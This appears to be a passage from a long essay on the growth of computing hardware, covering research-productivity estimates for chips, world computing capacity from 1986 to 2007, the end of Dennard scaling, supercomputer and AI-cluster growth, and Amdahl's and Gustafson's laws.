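The last row uses the β that Bloom and colleagues estimated for semiconductors. Allowing for duplicated work would not change the regime, because a record of steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β. For chips that ratio is 5, so a λ of 3/4 implies a β of 0.15, and λ is still larger than β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar adjustment for the whole economy, where a λ of 3/4 lowers the estimate of β from 3.1 to 2.4, which still leaves λ far below β.

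### Why the estimate may not carry over

The β in the last row comes from a period when people did the research. Applying it to computers requires several further assumptions, so the row is not a forecast.

The equation R = N × A assumes that doubling computing speed doubles research. But chip research also needs factories, test wafers and physical experiments, and if these are the bottleneck, faster computers may add little. The transistor count may also overstate the gain in useful speed. If speed had grown only half as fast as the transistor count, the same research effort would imply a β of 0.4.

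Computers also helped engineers design chips throughout the period, and the effective number of researchers does not fully capture that help. Suppose that each 1 percent increase in computing speed raised the output of a given research budget by θ percent. With λ at 1, the measured 0.2 is then β minus θ. If θ was 0.3, for example, the true β was 0.5. An explosion would require automation to raise θ by more than 0.2 from its historical level, so that it exceeds β. Full automation would raise θ to 1 if computing were the only input, but partial automation might not raise it enough.

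Duplication could also become worse. Bloom and colleagues note that doubling research within a single year would probably waste more effort than doubling it gradually. In their data, effort doubled about once a decade, but in the last row of the table, research input doubles every few weeks by the third year. Still, λ would have to fall below 0.2 to prevent the explosion at a β of 0.2, meaning that doubling research would raise the growth rate by less than 15 percent.

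*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version of the equation without β, in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. If computers do the research, this version produces a double exponential, as Kurzweil's network equation does, and does not reach infinity at a finite date. It fits the chip record less naturally, because under it an 18-fold rise in effort should have raised the growth rate at least somewhat.

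A β measured on silicon chips may not apply to whatever replaces them, or to other kinds of research such as AI software, which needs its own estimates. Guzey and colleagues point out that an economist working a century or two earlier would have had to study gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and would have learned nothing about transistors. Bloom and colleagues address this problem with figures for the whole American economy, which include new technologies. Research productivity in those figures has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, so new fields have not made up for progress getting harder in old ones, at least as economists measure productivity.

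## The world's computers from 1986 to 2007

Kurzweil's chart, Nordhaus's cost series and the transistor record track how good computers or chips were, but not how many of them people had. Working out how much of the growth came from faster units and how much from more units also requires a count of the units. Hilbert and López (2011) provided one for 1986 to 2007 in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, published in *Science*.

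### What they counted

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López tracked 60 kinds of technology, from books and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones. For each kind, they multiplied the number of devices by the performance of one device, then added up the results. Because people keep devices for years, the researchers treated each year's stock as a mix of older, slower models and newer ones. They drew on more than 1,100 sources, including international databases, sales figures and product specifications. They interpolated where the sources had gaps and looked for a reasonable middle value where sources disagreed.

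The researchers divided computers into two groups. The first is general-purpose computers, whose users decide what they do. It has six families: pocket calculators, personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, videogame consoles, and mobile phones together with handheld organizers. The second is application-specific computers, which are chips built into other equipment for a fixed task. The researchers sampled three types: microcontrollers, which run appliances and cars; digital signal processors, which convert between analog and digital signals in devices such as modems; and graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw images on screens. A PC's main processor therefore belongs to the first group and its graphics chip to the second.

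Hilbert and López used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, as their common unit because the available statistics used it. An instruction is one basic step of a processor, such as adding two numbers. They considered their computing estimates less solid than those for storage and communication, where information theory provides a standard unit, the bit.

### What 58 percent a year amounts to

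The world's general-purpose computing capacity grew from 3.0 × 10⁸ MIPS in 1986 to 6.4 × 10¹² in 2007, an increase of about 21,000-fold, or 61 percent a year. Hilbert and López give the better-known figure of 58 percent in their abstract without mentioning that it is the growth per person. At that rate, capacity per person doubles every 18 months, or 14 times in 21 years.

| | Growth per person, per year | Doubling time | Growth per person over 21 years |
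|---|---|---|---|
| Application-specific computing | 83% | 14 months | about 320,000-fold |
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 18 months | about 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 34 months | about 180-fold |
| Storage | 23% | 40 months | about 80-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 12.3 years | about 3.4-fold |

General-purpose capacity grew much faster than average in the middle of the period. It grew 47 percent a year from 1986 to 1993, 82 percent from 1993 to 2000, and 56 percent from 2000 to 2007. In Kurzweil's model the growth rate keeps rising, but here it rose and then fell most of the way back.

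Application-specific capacity appears to fit his model better, since its growth rate rose from 70 to 87 to 101 percent a year, but the switch from microcontrollers to GPUs may account for some or all of this acceleration. Microcontrollers supplied 90 percent of the capacity in 1986, and GPUs supplied 97 percent in 2007. When one component of a total grows faster than the others, its share increases and the total's growth rate rises towards that component's rate, even if every component grows at a constant rate.

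### From calculators to game consoles

In 1986 pocket calculators held 41 percent of the world's general-purpose computing capacity, more than any other kind of device. By 2000 personal computers held 86 percent. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) puts the shares for 2007 at 66 percent for personal computers, 25 percent for game consoles, 6 percent for mobile phones and organizers, and 3 percent for servers and mainframes. Supercomputers had 0.3 percent and calculators 0.03 percent.

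General-purpose machines fell from 41 percent of all the capacity that Hilbert and López counted in 1986 to only 3 percent in 2007, when nearly all the rest was in graphics chips. The well-known growth rate of 58 percent for general-purpose machines therefore describes a small part of the capacity in 2007.

### More devices or better ones

In *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more...*, Hilbert (2014) separated the two sources of growth. He divided the number of devices at the end of a period by the number at the start, and did the same for the average performance of a device. Multiplying the two ratios gives the growth in capacity. For storage and communication, he added a third ratio for compression software, which lets the same hardware hold or carry more information. For computing, he used only the first two ratios because he lacked adequate data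 on improvements in algorithms.

| Growth per year | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 | 1986–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose computers** | | | | |
| Number of devices | 8% | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Average speed | 36% | 70% | 42% | 49% |
| Total capacity | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% |
| **Application-specific computers** | | | | |
| Number of devices | 16% | 15% | 11% | 14% |
| Average speed | 47% | 63% | 81% | 63% |
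| Total capacity | 70% | 87% | 101% | 86% |

Over the 21 years, the number of general-purpose computers grew about fivefold and their average speed more than 4,000-fold. In logarithmic terms, speed accounts for 84 percent of the growth and number for 16 percent. (At one point Hilbert's text gives 61 and 86 percent as the growth in the number of computers, but his table makes clear that these are the rates for capacity.)

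Hilbert concluded that, across all the technologies, better technology had contributed two to six times as much as additional devices. General-purpose computing is at the top of that range, since the 49 percent from better technology is about six times the 8 percent from additional devices; with logarithmic rates the ratio is closer to five. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Martin Hilbert on the world's information capacity*, he described the finding as about "global bits capacity", which could give the impression that it excluded computing.

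Additional devices mattered more where a technology was still spreading. The number of digital telecommunication subscriptions grew 23 percent a year, while the hardware performance of each subscription grew 5 percent and compression improved 7 percent. Broadcasting, still mostly analog in 2007, also grew mainly because there were more receivers.

The boom of the 1990s came entirely from speed. The average general-purpose computer improved about twice as fast as before, while growth in the number of computers slipped from 8 to 7 percent a year. If people bought more computers because they were faster, the effect did not appear in the same seven years. Growth in the number reached 10 percent after 2000, but three periods are too few to tell whether this was a delayed response or simply the spread of mobile phones.

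### How the mix affects the split

Hilbert's "average speed" changes for two reasons: each type of device gets faster, and people switch from one type to another. If wᵢ is the share of type *i* in the number of devices and sᵢ is its speed, total capacity is

C = n × Σ wᵢsᵢ

The sum is the average speed, and it rises if the speeds improve or the shares shift towards faster types. Suppose a town has 100 calculators that each perform 1 operation per second and 10 PCs that each perform 100. Its capacity is 1,100 operations per second. The town later replaces 50 of the calculators with PCs that are no faster than the ones it already had. It still has 110 devices, but its capacity is now 6,050, or 5.5 times as much. The method attributes all of this growth to better technology, although neither type of device became faster.

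The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. Billions of people had mobile phones by 2007, yet phones supplied only 6 percent of general-purpose capacity. Each new phone added one to the number of devices and lowered the average speed, however much phones were improving.

In Hilbert's storage figures, the average hardware capacity of a digital storage device grew 33 percent a year between 2000 and 2007. The average for all storage devices, including analog ones, fell 7 percent a year over the same period because the number of video cassettes, which held a lot of information for an analog medium, declined sharply.

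The transistor record gives a rough idea of how much the mix of computers could matter. Doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 1,450 over 21 years, while average device speed rose more than 4,000-fold. The replacement of calculators by PCs may explain part of the difference, but so may higher clock speeds and better processor designs. Even if the mix explained all of the difference, faster devices would still account for well over half of the growth. Hilbert divides computers into 66 subtypes, so it should be possible to calculate the growth with the mix held constant, but his published split combines changes in the mix with improvements within each subtype.

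### Saturation

When the number of devices stops growing, capacity grows only as fast as performance. Hilbert found this pattern in storage, where the number of devices held steady at 22 to 23 per person from 2000 while capacity kept growing 28 percent a year. The plateau was partly due to analog devices disappearing while the number of digital devices still grew 7 percent a year. In telecommunication, he put saturation at two to three subscriptions per person in developed countries, but subscriptions worldwide were still growing 10 percent a year.

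Hilbert extends the conclusion to computing, writing that capacity continues to expand "despite stagnating stocks of devices and subscriptions". His table does not support this for computers. The number of general-purpose devices grew faster from 2000 to 2007 than in either earlier period, and the number of application-specific ones still grew 11 percent a year. A limit per person is also plausible for things people carry or keep at home, but there is no obvious reason for it to apply to chips in data centers.

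### Idle capacity and usefulness

The totals are calculated as if every computer ran at full speed all day. Hilbert and López also estimated capacity weighted by the time people spent using their machines, and it came to only 6 to 9 percent of the installed total. Even that overstates the work done, because a computer in use rarely runs at its limit. In research notes on the world's computing, Naik (2014) cites a much lower guess from Kurzweil, who thought home computers used 0.1 to 1 percent of their capacity.

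Idle time has little effect on the growth rate, since moving from one end of the 6 to 9 percent range to the other would change the 21,000-fold increase by a factor of about 1.6. It has a large effect on each type of machine's share of capacity over the period. Weighted by hours of use, servers and mainframes had 89 percent of general-purpose capacity in 1986, so calculators, which had most of the installed capacity, can have had at most 11 percent. Personal computers led in 2007 by either measure, with 66 percent of installed capacity and 52 percent of capacity in use. The share held by supercomputers, which run almost continuously, was 0.3 percent of installed capacity and 4 percent of capacity in use.

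The count also gives every instruction equal weight, whether a processor is forecasting the weather or drawing a monster in a game. World GDP grew about 6 percent a year over the period, or 3.4-fold in total, so the economic value of computing did not rise in proportion to the number of instructions. On the other hand, better algorithms got more work out of each instruction, and Hilbert and López could not include that gain. The total measures throughput rather than serial speed, and no one could have applied all of it to one problem because it was spread over a huge number of separate devices.

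### Estimates after 2007

Hilbert's website lists later updates for storage and telecommunication but none for computing. Naik extrapolated the old trend to early 2014 in notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that were not independently reviewed. He estimated that general-purpose capacity was 15 to 50 times the 2007 figure, or roughly 1 to 3 × 10²⁰ instructions per second. For all computing hardware, including application-specific chips, he guessed 10²² to 10²⁴ operations per second at full use.

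Grace (2016), of the research group AI Impacts, checked the larger estimate against hardware prices. Updated to 2016, the estimate was between 3 × 10²² and 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second, which would have cost between 40 and 4,000 percent of the world's wealth at the going price of hardware. She therefore based her own estimate on hardware spending of roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion a year, which implied a world total of at most 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second. She set the lower limit at 2 × 10²⁰, Hilbert and López's figure for 2007, because the total had probably not shrunk since then.

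Even the upper limit implies growth of only about 25 percent a year since 2007, compared with 86 percent a year for application-specific capacity over the previous two decades. Grace had no explanation for the abrupt slowdown. Her spending figures were rough, and she treated a floating-point operation as equivalent to an instruction, so part of the slowdown may come from the change of method. An error in the 2007 count could also contribute, though Grace found that the hardware counted would have cost about $1 trillion, a believable 1.5 percent of world output. Her wealth comparison is still strong evidence against extending the old growth rates past 2007, since even the lowest extrapolated total was 20 times what spending could support.

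## Processors after clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock sets the pace of its work. For decades each generation of chips ran at a higher clock speed than the last, which was one of the main reasons computers got faster. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2005, shortly before Hilbert and López's count ends in 2007. Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip, and supercomputer builders used far more cores in each machine. Unlike a faster clock, extra cores help only with work that can be divided among them.

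### How smaller transistors became faster

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM had worked out why miniaturization made chips faster. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974) showed how to shrink a transistor without disrupting how it works. They divided its dimensions and voltages by the same factor, κ, and multiplied the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ, which kept the electric fields inside the transistor the same. This method became known as Dennard scaling. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical κ for one generation of chips.

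| Property | Multiplied by | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit of area | κ² | 2.0 |
| Delay of each circuit | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Energy each time a circuit switches | 1/κ³ | 0.36 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

The delay falls because a smaller circuit has less capacitance, so it needs less charge to change its voltage. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of κ, so the energy falls by a factor of κ³.

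Shrinking the transistors once therefore increased both their speed and their number. A chip of the same size had twice as many circuits, each able to switch 1.4 times as often, so it could perform about 2.7 times as many switching operations per second. Its power stayed the same because each operation used correspondingly less energy. Dennard and colleagues tested the idea with a κ of 5. The electrical behavior of their small transistors closely matched that of the large ones, with currents and voltages a fifth as high.

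The speed of a single processor on standard benchmarks grew by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004, according to the National Research Council. Smaller transistors accounted for only part of this growth. Designers also divided each instruction into shorter steps, which let them raise clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling alone allowed but also increased power use.

### Why clock speeds stalled

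The 1974 paper had already identified the weak point. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Dennard scaling requires them to keep lowering it. How steeply the leak grows depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. In 1974 the leak was a concern mainly for memory chips. Three decades later it was large enough to stop manufacturers from reducing voltages much further.

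If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls by a factor of κ instead of κ³. A chip with κ² as many circuits, each switching κ times as often, then uses κ² times as much power per unit of area, or about twice as much with each generation. Even if the clock speed stays the same, power per unit of area rises 40 percent.

Chips had little room for further increases in power. The National Research Council put the physical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per chip. Intel's Pentium 4 570J, which ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz, billions of clock ticks per second), was already rated at 115 watts. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* describes predictions from 2002 that processors would reach 30 GHz by 2010. In 2019, The Next Platform still put the upper limit at about 5 GHz.

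| Processor | Year | Cores | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 386 | 1985 | 1 | 0.016 GHz |
| Intel Pentium 4 570J | 2004 | 1 | 3.8 GHz |
| Fujitsu A64FX, in the Fugaku supercomputer | 2020 | 48 | 2.2 GHz |
| LX2, in the LineShine supercomputer | 2026 | 304 | 1.55 GHz |

Clock speed rose about 240-fold in the 19 years to 2004, or 33 percent a year. The supercomputer chips in the last two rows run more slowly than the Pentium 4 did, but have dozens or hundreds of cores.

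When power is the limit, a chip can do more work with several slower cores than with one fast core. The power a core uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower core can run at a lower voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, switching power falls with the cube of clock speed. Two cores at 80 percent of full speed then use about 1.02 times the switching power of one core at full speed (2 × 0.8³) and can do 1.6 times as much work, provided the work divides evenly between them.

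Intel and AMD began selling dual-core processors for desktop computers in 2005. The National Research Council warned that chips with many cores would also run into power limits within a few years. Leakage limits the benefit of using more but slower cores, since designers cannot keep lowering the voltage as they slow the cores down.

### What happened to supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest known supercomputers twice a year since 1993. The ranking is based on High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which each machine solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. According to an article on the TOP500 website, performance on the list had historically grown somewhat faster than Moore's law because builders also put more chips in each machine.

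The table divides the speed of several number-one machines by their number of cores. Whole-machine speeds are in trillions of operations per second (teraflop/s), and per-core speeds are in billions (gigaflop/s). The figures for the last three machines come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

| Number-one machine | List | Teraflop/s | Cores | Gigaflop/s per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | June 1993 | 0.0597 | 1,024 | 0.058 |
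| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | 35.9 | 5,120 | 7.0 |
| Fugaku | November 2020 | 442,010 | 7,630,848 | 57.9 |
| El Capitan | November 2025 | 1,809,000 | 11,340,000 | 159.5 |
| LineShine | November 2026 | 2,198,400 | 13,789,440 | 159.4 |

From these figures one can calculate how fast each factor grew.

| Growth per year | Number of cores | Speed per core | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2002 | 20% | 70% | 104% |
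| 2002–2020 | 49% | 12% | 67% |
| 2020–2026 | 10% | 18% | 31% |

In logarithmic terms, speed per core supplied 75 percent of the growth before 2002, but only 22 percent between 2002 and 2020. The contrast is partly due to using the Earth Simulator, whose cores were unusually powerful, as the dividing point. IBM's BlueGene/L, which took first place in November 2004, had 32,768 cores at about 2.2 gigaflop/s each. If BlueGene/L is the dividing point instead, speed per core's share falls from about half to just under 40 percent, a much smaller shift towards more cores.

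Speed per core recovered after 2020 without faster clocks. At peak, each core in Fugaku can complete 32 operations per clock cycle and each core in LineShine 128, so the extra speed comes from parallel work inside the core. The core count includes the main blocks of graphics chips as well as conventional processor cores (The Next Platform, 2025). El Capitan uses both kinds and LineShine only conventional ones, so their nearly identical speed per core is a coincidence. By this count, LineShine's entire 22 percent lead over El Capitan comes from having more cores, and it uses 42 percent more power.

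Growth across the whole list slowed too. Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's authors, told Data Center Knowledge that performance had grown about 80 percent a year until 2013 and about 40 percent a year since. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 14 months to about two years. He blamed the slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling. According to The Next Platform, growth in the speed of the 500th machine had already slowed in 2008, five years before growth in the list's total did.

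Strohmaier attributes the delay to differences between the buyers of large and small machines. Companies, which owned many of the smaller ones, bought less when new chips offered less for the money. Government laboratories had steady budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and bought larger machines. For about five years, then, the slowdown in processor speed made the number of processors grow faster in machines at the top of the list. By 2013 the laboratories could not always keep waiting, partly because they also needed better memory and networks. The recession of 2007 to 2009 is another possible cause, but the slowdown persisted long after it ended.

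The lower rate has held since then. The combined speed of all 500 machines grew 42 percent a year, from 2.43 million teraflop/s in November 2020 (TOP500, 2020) to 19.57 million in November 2026. In the six months to June 2026, the total grew 25 percent, as the average number of cores per machine rose 13 percent and the average speed per core rose 11 percent.

In the following six months the total grew only 4.4 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new machines in November, the fewest ever. The slowdown probably reflects who bought the hardware more than how fast it improved. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that AI companies are buying up memory and other components, and that the list's organizers think growth has shifted to AI data centers. Many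 large machines never appear on the list because their owners don't submit results.

### Amdahl's law

A machine with a thousand cores rarely finishes a job a thousand times sooner. The computer architect Gene Amdahl explained why in 1967. Suppose a job takes one hour on one unit, and let p be the share of that hour spent on work that can run in parallel. The remaining share, 1 − p, is spent on steps that must run one after another.

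On N units that are each s times as fast as the original, the sequential part takes (1 − p)/s hours. The parallel part takes p/(sN) hours, because all N units share it. Dividing the original hour by the sum gives

speed-up = s / [(1 − p) + p/N]

The usual version of Amdahl's law sets s, the speed of each unit, to 1. Letting s vary shows how the effect of faster units differs from the effect of more units, here for a job that is 95 percent parallel.

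| Machine | Total capacity | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, four times as fast | 4 | 4 |
| Two units, twice as fast | 4 | 3.8 |
| Four units at the original speed | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 units at the original speed | 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 1,000 units, twice as fast | 2,000 | 39.3 |

The first three machines have the same total capacity but finish the job at different times. At the original speed, no number of units can make the job 20 times as fast, because the sequential 5 percent still takes three minutes. Doubling the speed of every unit halves those three minutes as well. (In practice, a faster processor often has to wait for data from memory, so doubling the clock speed may not double the speed of a real program.)

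The law also limits how much compound growth can speed up a job. If a system starts with one unit, and unit speed and the number of units both grow 60 percent a year, capacity rises 280-fold in six years but the job runs only 157 times as fast. Over the next six years, capacity rises another 280-fold but the job speeds up only another 34-fold. Eventually the parallel part takes almost no time, and the job speeds up only as fast as the units do.

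### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law assumes that people use a larger machine for the same job. In 1988 John Gustafson, then at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, objected that people usually give a larger machine a larger job. He and his colleagues had achieved speed-ups above 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors by making the problems larger as they used more processors.

Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and asked how long one original unit would need for the larger job. Let q be the parallel share of the running time on the large machine. With unit speed included, his formula is

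speed-up = s × [(1 − q) + qN]

Suppose a weather service allows one hour for each forecast. Sequential steps, such as loading the observations, take three minutes, and calculations for a grid of points covering the atmosphere take the other 57. With 1,000 units at the original speed, the service can do 1,000 times as many grid calculations in that time as with one. A single unit would need 3 + 57,000 minutes, or almost 40 days, to produce the same forecast, so the speed-up is about 950.

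Amdahl's formula gives the same answer for this larger job. If one unit did all the work, the sequential steps would take 3 of 57,003 minutes, so p is about 99.995 percent. The two men disagreed about what happens to p as machines grow. Amdahl's limit applies if the job stays the same, and Gustafson's result applies if people have a use for a larger job whose sequential part stays small.

More units therefore let people attempt more in a given time, while faster units shorten the wait for a result. With 1,000 units, the weather service gets a more detailed forecast but still waits an hour for it. It could instead use them to produce the old forecast in just over three minutes, but getting below three minutes would require faster units or a method with fewer sequential steps. A similar limit applies to language models, which normally generate text one piece after another.

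Finishing a computation sooner can matter more than running a larger one. The National Research Council notes that a forecast for tomorrow is useless if it takes 24 hours to compute, but valuable if it takes 12. Halving the distance between a simulation's grid points in all three dimensions, and the time step with it, multiplies the work by 16, so the thousandfold increase allows a grid only about 5.6 times as fine.

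The TOP500 test follows Gustafson's approach, because owners choose a set of equations large enough to keep their machines busy. Its growth rates therefore mostly measure improvement in the ability to solve larger problems.

### Communication delay

Neither formula includes the time that units spend exchanging data. If that time is d(N), in hours, Amdahl's formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / {[(1 − p) + p/N]/s + d(N)}

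Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one unit, is 95 percent parallel, and needs an extra 0.01 minutes of communication for every unit in the machine. On 100 units it takes 5 + 0.95 + 1 = 6.95 minutes, a speed-up of about 14. On 1,000 units it takes 15.1 minutes, a speed-up of less than 7, because communication takes 10 of those minutes. Adding units beyond about 100 makes the job slower. Networks that combine messages in stages can make the communication delay grow more slowly, but they can't remove it.

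Faster units don't solve this problem either. Doubling the speed of the 100 units cuts the calculation time from 5.95 minutes to just under 3, but communication still takes a minute, so the job runs only 1.75 times as fast as before.

The delay begins inside the chip. Dennard and colleagues found that shrinking a wire leaves its response time unchanged, because its resistance rises as its capacitance falls. As transistors became faster, signals therefore took longer relative to the calculations. Between chips, network hardware adds to the delay. *Dennard scaling*, an online explainer, points out that network switches are processors too, so their delays also stopped improving much.

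Every computer design is limited by the time data takes to travel across the machine. Light in an optical fiber takes about 250 nanoseconds to travel 50 meters. In that time, each LineShine core has almost 400 clock ticks and could complete about 50,000 operations at its peak rate. The computer architect Bill Dally expected that by 2020, waiting for data from across a large machine would take as long as about 700,000 operations.

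Giving each unit a larger piece of the problem reduces the communication needed per calculation, which supports Gustafson's argument. If each unit handles a cube of grid points, it has to exchange data mainly about the points on the surface. In a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 points, 49 percent are on the surface, compared with 6 percent in a cube of 100 × 100 × 100. Dividing a fixed problem among more units makes each piece smaller, so each unit has to communicate more per calculation.

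HPL does many calculations for each number moved, so its results hide much of the time spent moving data. A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), uses equations in which most of the coefficients are zero. Jack Dongarra, who helped create both tests, told Data Center Knowledge that large scientific problems usually involve equations like these. HPCG requires machines to fetch data constantly, both from their own memory and from other units. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL, but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG.

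## The largest AI machines since 2019

The TOP500 list misses most of the machines that train AI models, so Pilz and colleagues compiled their own dataset from company announcements, news reports and other public records. In their data, more chips and faster chips contributed about equally to growth.

### Growth in the top ten

The researchers defined an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus with at least 1 percent of the capacity of the largest system then operating. They found 501 for the period from January 2019 to February 2025, and were confident that 389 of these were running. To measure growth among the largest machines, they used the 57 that ranked among the world's ten largest when they began operating. They fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale to each property of those machines.

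| | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity (16-bit) | 2.54 | 2.35–2.74 |
| Number of chips | 1.60 | 1.45–1.78 |
| Speed per chip | 1.60 | 1.49–1.71 |
| Power | 1.95 | 1.77–2.15 |
| Capacity per watt | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 |
| Hardware cost | 1.92 | 1.76–2.11 |
| Capacity per dollar | 1.36 | 1.29–1.42 |

Given these intervals, the number of chips could account for about 40 to 60 percent of the growth in logarithmic terms. Chip count mattered more for companies than for other owners. The leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, with 82 percent more chips and 50 percent more speed per chip each year, so chip count accounted for about 60 percent of their growth. The leading machines of governments and universities grew 1.9-fold a year. By March 2025, El Capitan, the largest public machine, had 22 percent of the capacity of Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's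 company xAI (now SpaceXAI).

Even the public machines grew faster than the leaders of the TOP500 list, whose speed rose about 45 percent a year between 1994 and 2023. Pilz and colleagues say AI machines grew faster because chip designers could specialize in the large grids of numbers that AI models use, and because companies raised their budgets much faster than governments did.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and very few of Google's chips. A large machine missing from the early years would make the fitted growth rate too high, and one missing from the later years would make it too low.

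### From Summit to Colossus

The largest machine in the dataset at the start of 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, each 7.9 times as fast, so its capacity was 57 times as large.

A footnote in the paper gives Summit's capacity as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is ten times too high and would make Colossus less than six times as fast as Summit. Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so Summit's 27,648 V100s come to 3.46 × 10¹⁸, the number in the paper's table of record holders.

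| Largest machine in the dataset | As of | Chips | Trillion operations per second per chip | Total capacity (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | June 2019 | 27,648 | 125 | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ |
| Sunway OceanLight | June 2021 | about 108,000 | 55 | 5.95 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier | June 2022 | about 38,000 | 380 | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | June 2024 | about 25,000 | 990 | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ |
| Colossus | March 2025 | 200,000 | 990 | 1.98 × 10²⁰ |

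Among the largest machines, growth came first from faster chips and then from more of them. Meta's 2024 machine had slightly fewer chips than Summit, so its sevenfold advantage came entirely from faster chips. Colossus then raised the record eightfold in nine months by using more chips of the same speed. The jump was probably less abrupt than it appears in the table, because Epoch AI has since estimated that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, already had the capacity of 80,000 H100s in August 2024. The order is still consistent with the investment cycle that Pilz and colleagues describe.

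Capacity grew about 1.9-fold a year from Summit to Colossus, well below the fitted 2.5-fold, which would have produced about 310-fold growth over the same six years. The difference arises mainly because Summit was far above the trend. A line rising at the fitted rate to reach Colossus in March 2025 would have been at less than a fifth of Summit's capacity in January 2019. Summit also isn't among the 57 machines in the fit, because it went into service in 2018. The fitted rate therefore describes how quickly the capacity of new members of the top ten grew, including the years they spent catching up with Summit. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that several machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above their later trend, but they can't tell whether these really were the largest of their time or whether the dataset lacks others from the following years.

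### Why these chips improved faster than average

The speed of the average AI chip in 16-bit arithmetic rose 38 percent a year, compared with 60 percent for the chips in leading machines. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to the owners of these machines buying the best chips available. That can only be part of the explanation, because buying better chips would produce faster growth only if their lead over the average chip also widened.

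The way chip generations replace one another may explain much of the rest. The H100 is 7.9 times as fast as the V100, an increase of about 40 percent a year over the period, which is close to the average chip's rate. But buyers switched in two jumps, from the V100 to the A100 and then to the H100, and a straight line fitted to such steps is steeper than one drawn from the first point to the last. With three steps of equal length and equal jumps between them, the fitted line rises a third more on a logarithmic scale than the steps do. For these chips, that raises 40 percent a year to about 56 percent, nearly the measured rate.

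Forecasts that assume each chip will keep improving 60 percent a year may be extrapolating a rate that depends partly on when the study began and ended.

### Power and cost

Owners usually don't publish a machine's power requirement, so Pilz and colleagues estimated it for 85 percent of the dataset. They multiplied each chip's rated power by the number of chips, then by 2.03 to allow for other computing equipment, and then by a factor for cooling and electrical losses. For Colossus, 700 watts × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10 gives about 310 megawatts (MW), the demand of roughly 250,000 American households.

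Nearly all the improvement in capacity per watt came from the chips. The factor for cooling and losses fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, which saved only a tenth of the electricity. The factor can't go below 1, so reducing it further would save little more.

Capacity per watt and per dollar improved much less from Summit to Colossus than the fitted trends would predict. Power rose 23-fold, from 13 to 300 MW, so capacity per watt improved only 2.5-fold, compared with sixfold on the trend. Part of this gap comes from inconsistent power estimates, since the formula used for Colossus would put Summit at about 21 MW. Hardware cost rose 35-fold, from $200 million to $7 billion, so capacity per dollar improved only 1.6-fold. However, Summit was unusually cheap because Oak Ridge got its chips at nearly half price, by one press estimate. The researchers also consider their cost figures accurate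 only to within a factor of three.

### Precision and peak speed

All the capacities above assume 16-bit numbers. Storing a number in fewer bits makes it less exact, like writing π as 3.14 instead of 3.14159265, but a chip needs less memory to store it and simpler circuits to multiply it. AI developers mostly trained models with 32-bit numbers until the late 2010s, when they moved to 16 bits, and some have since moved to 8. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so switching to 8 bits doubles the chip's speed without new hardware.

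The precision used for a comparison can change which machine looks larger, and by how much. On the TOP500's 64-bit test, Microsoft's Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku. In 8-bit arithmetic, Eagle is nearly seven times as fast, because Fugaku has no chips designed for low precision.

The choice of numerical precision also changes the split between speed and number. Pilz and colleagues repeated their analysis using the fastest of the 32-, 16- and 8-bit ratings for each machine. Total capacity still grew about 2.5-fold a year, but speed per chip grew 77 percent a year and the number of chips 46 percent, so speed's share of the growth rose to 60 percent. This version counts a machine's 8-bit speed from the day it was switched on, even if nobody was training models in 8-bit arithmetic yet. The 16-bit version has the opposite fault, as it leaves out a gain that developers did obtain.

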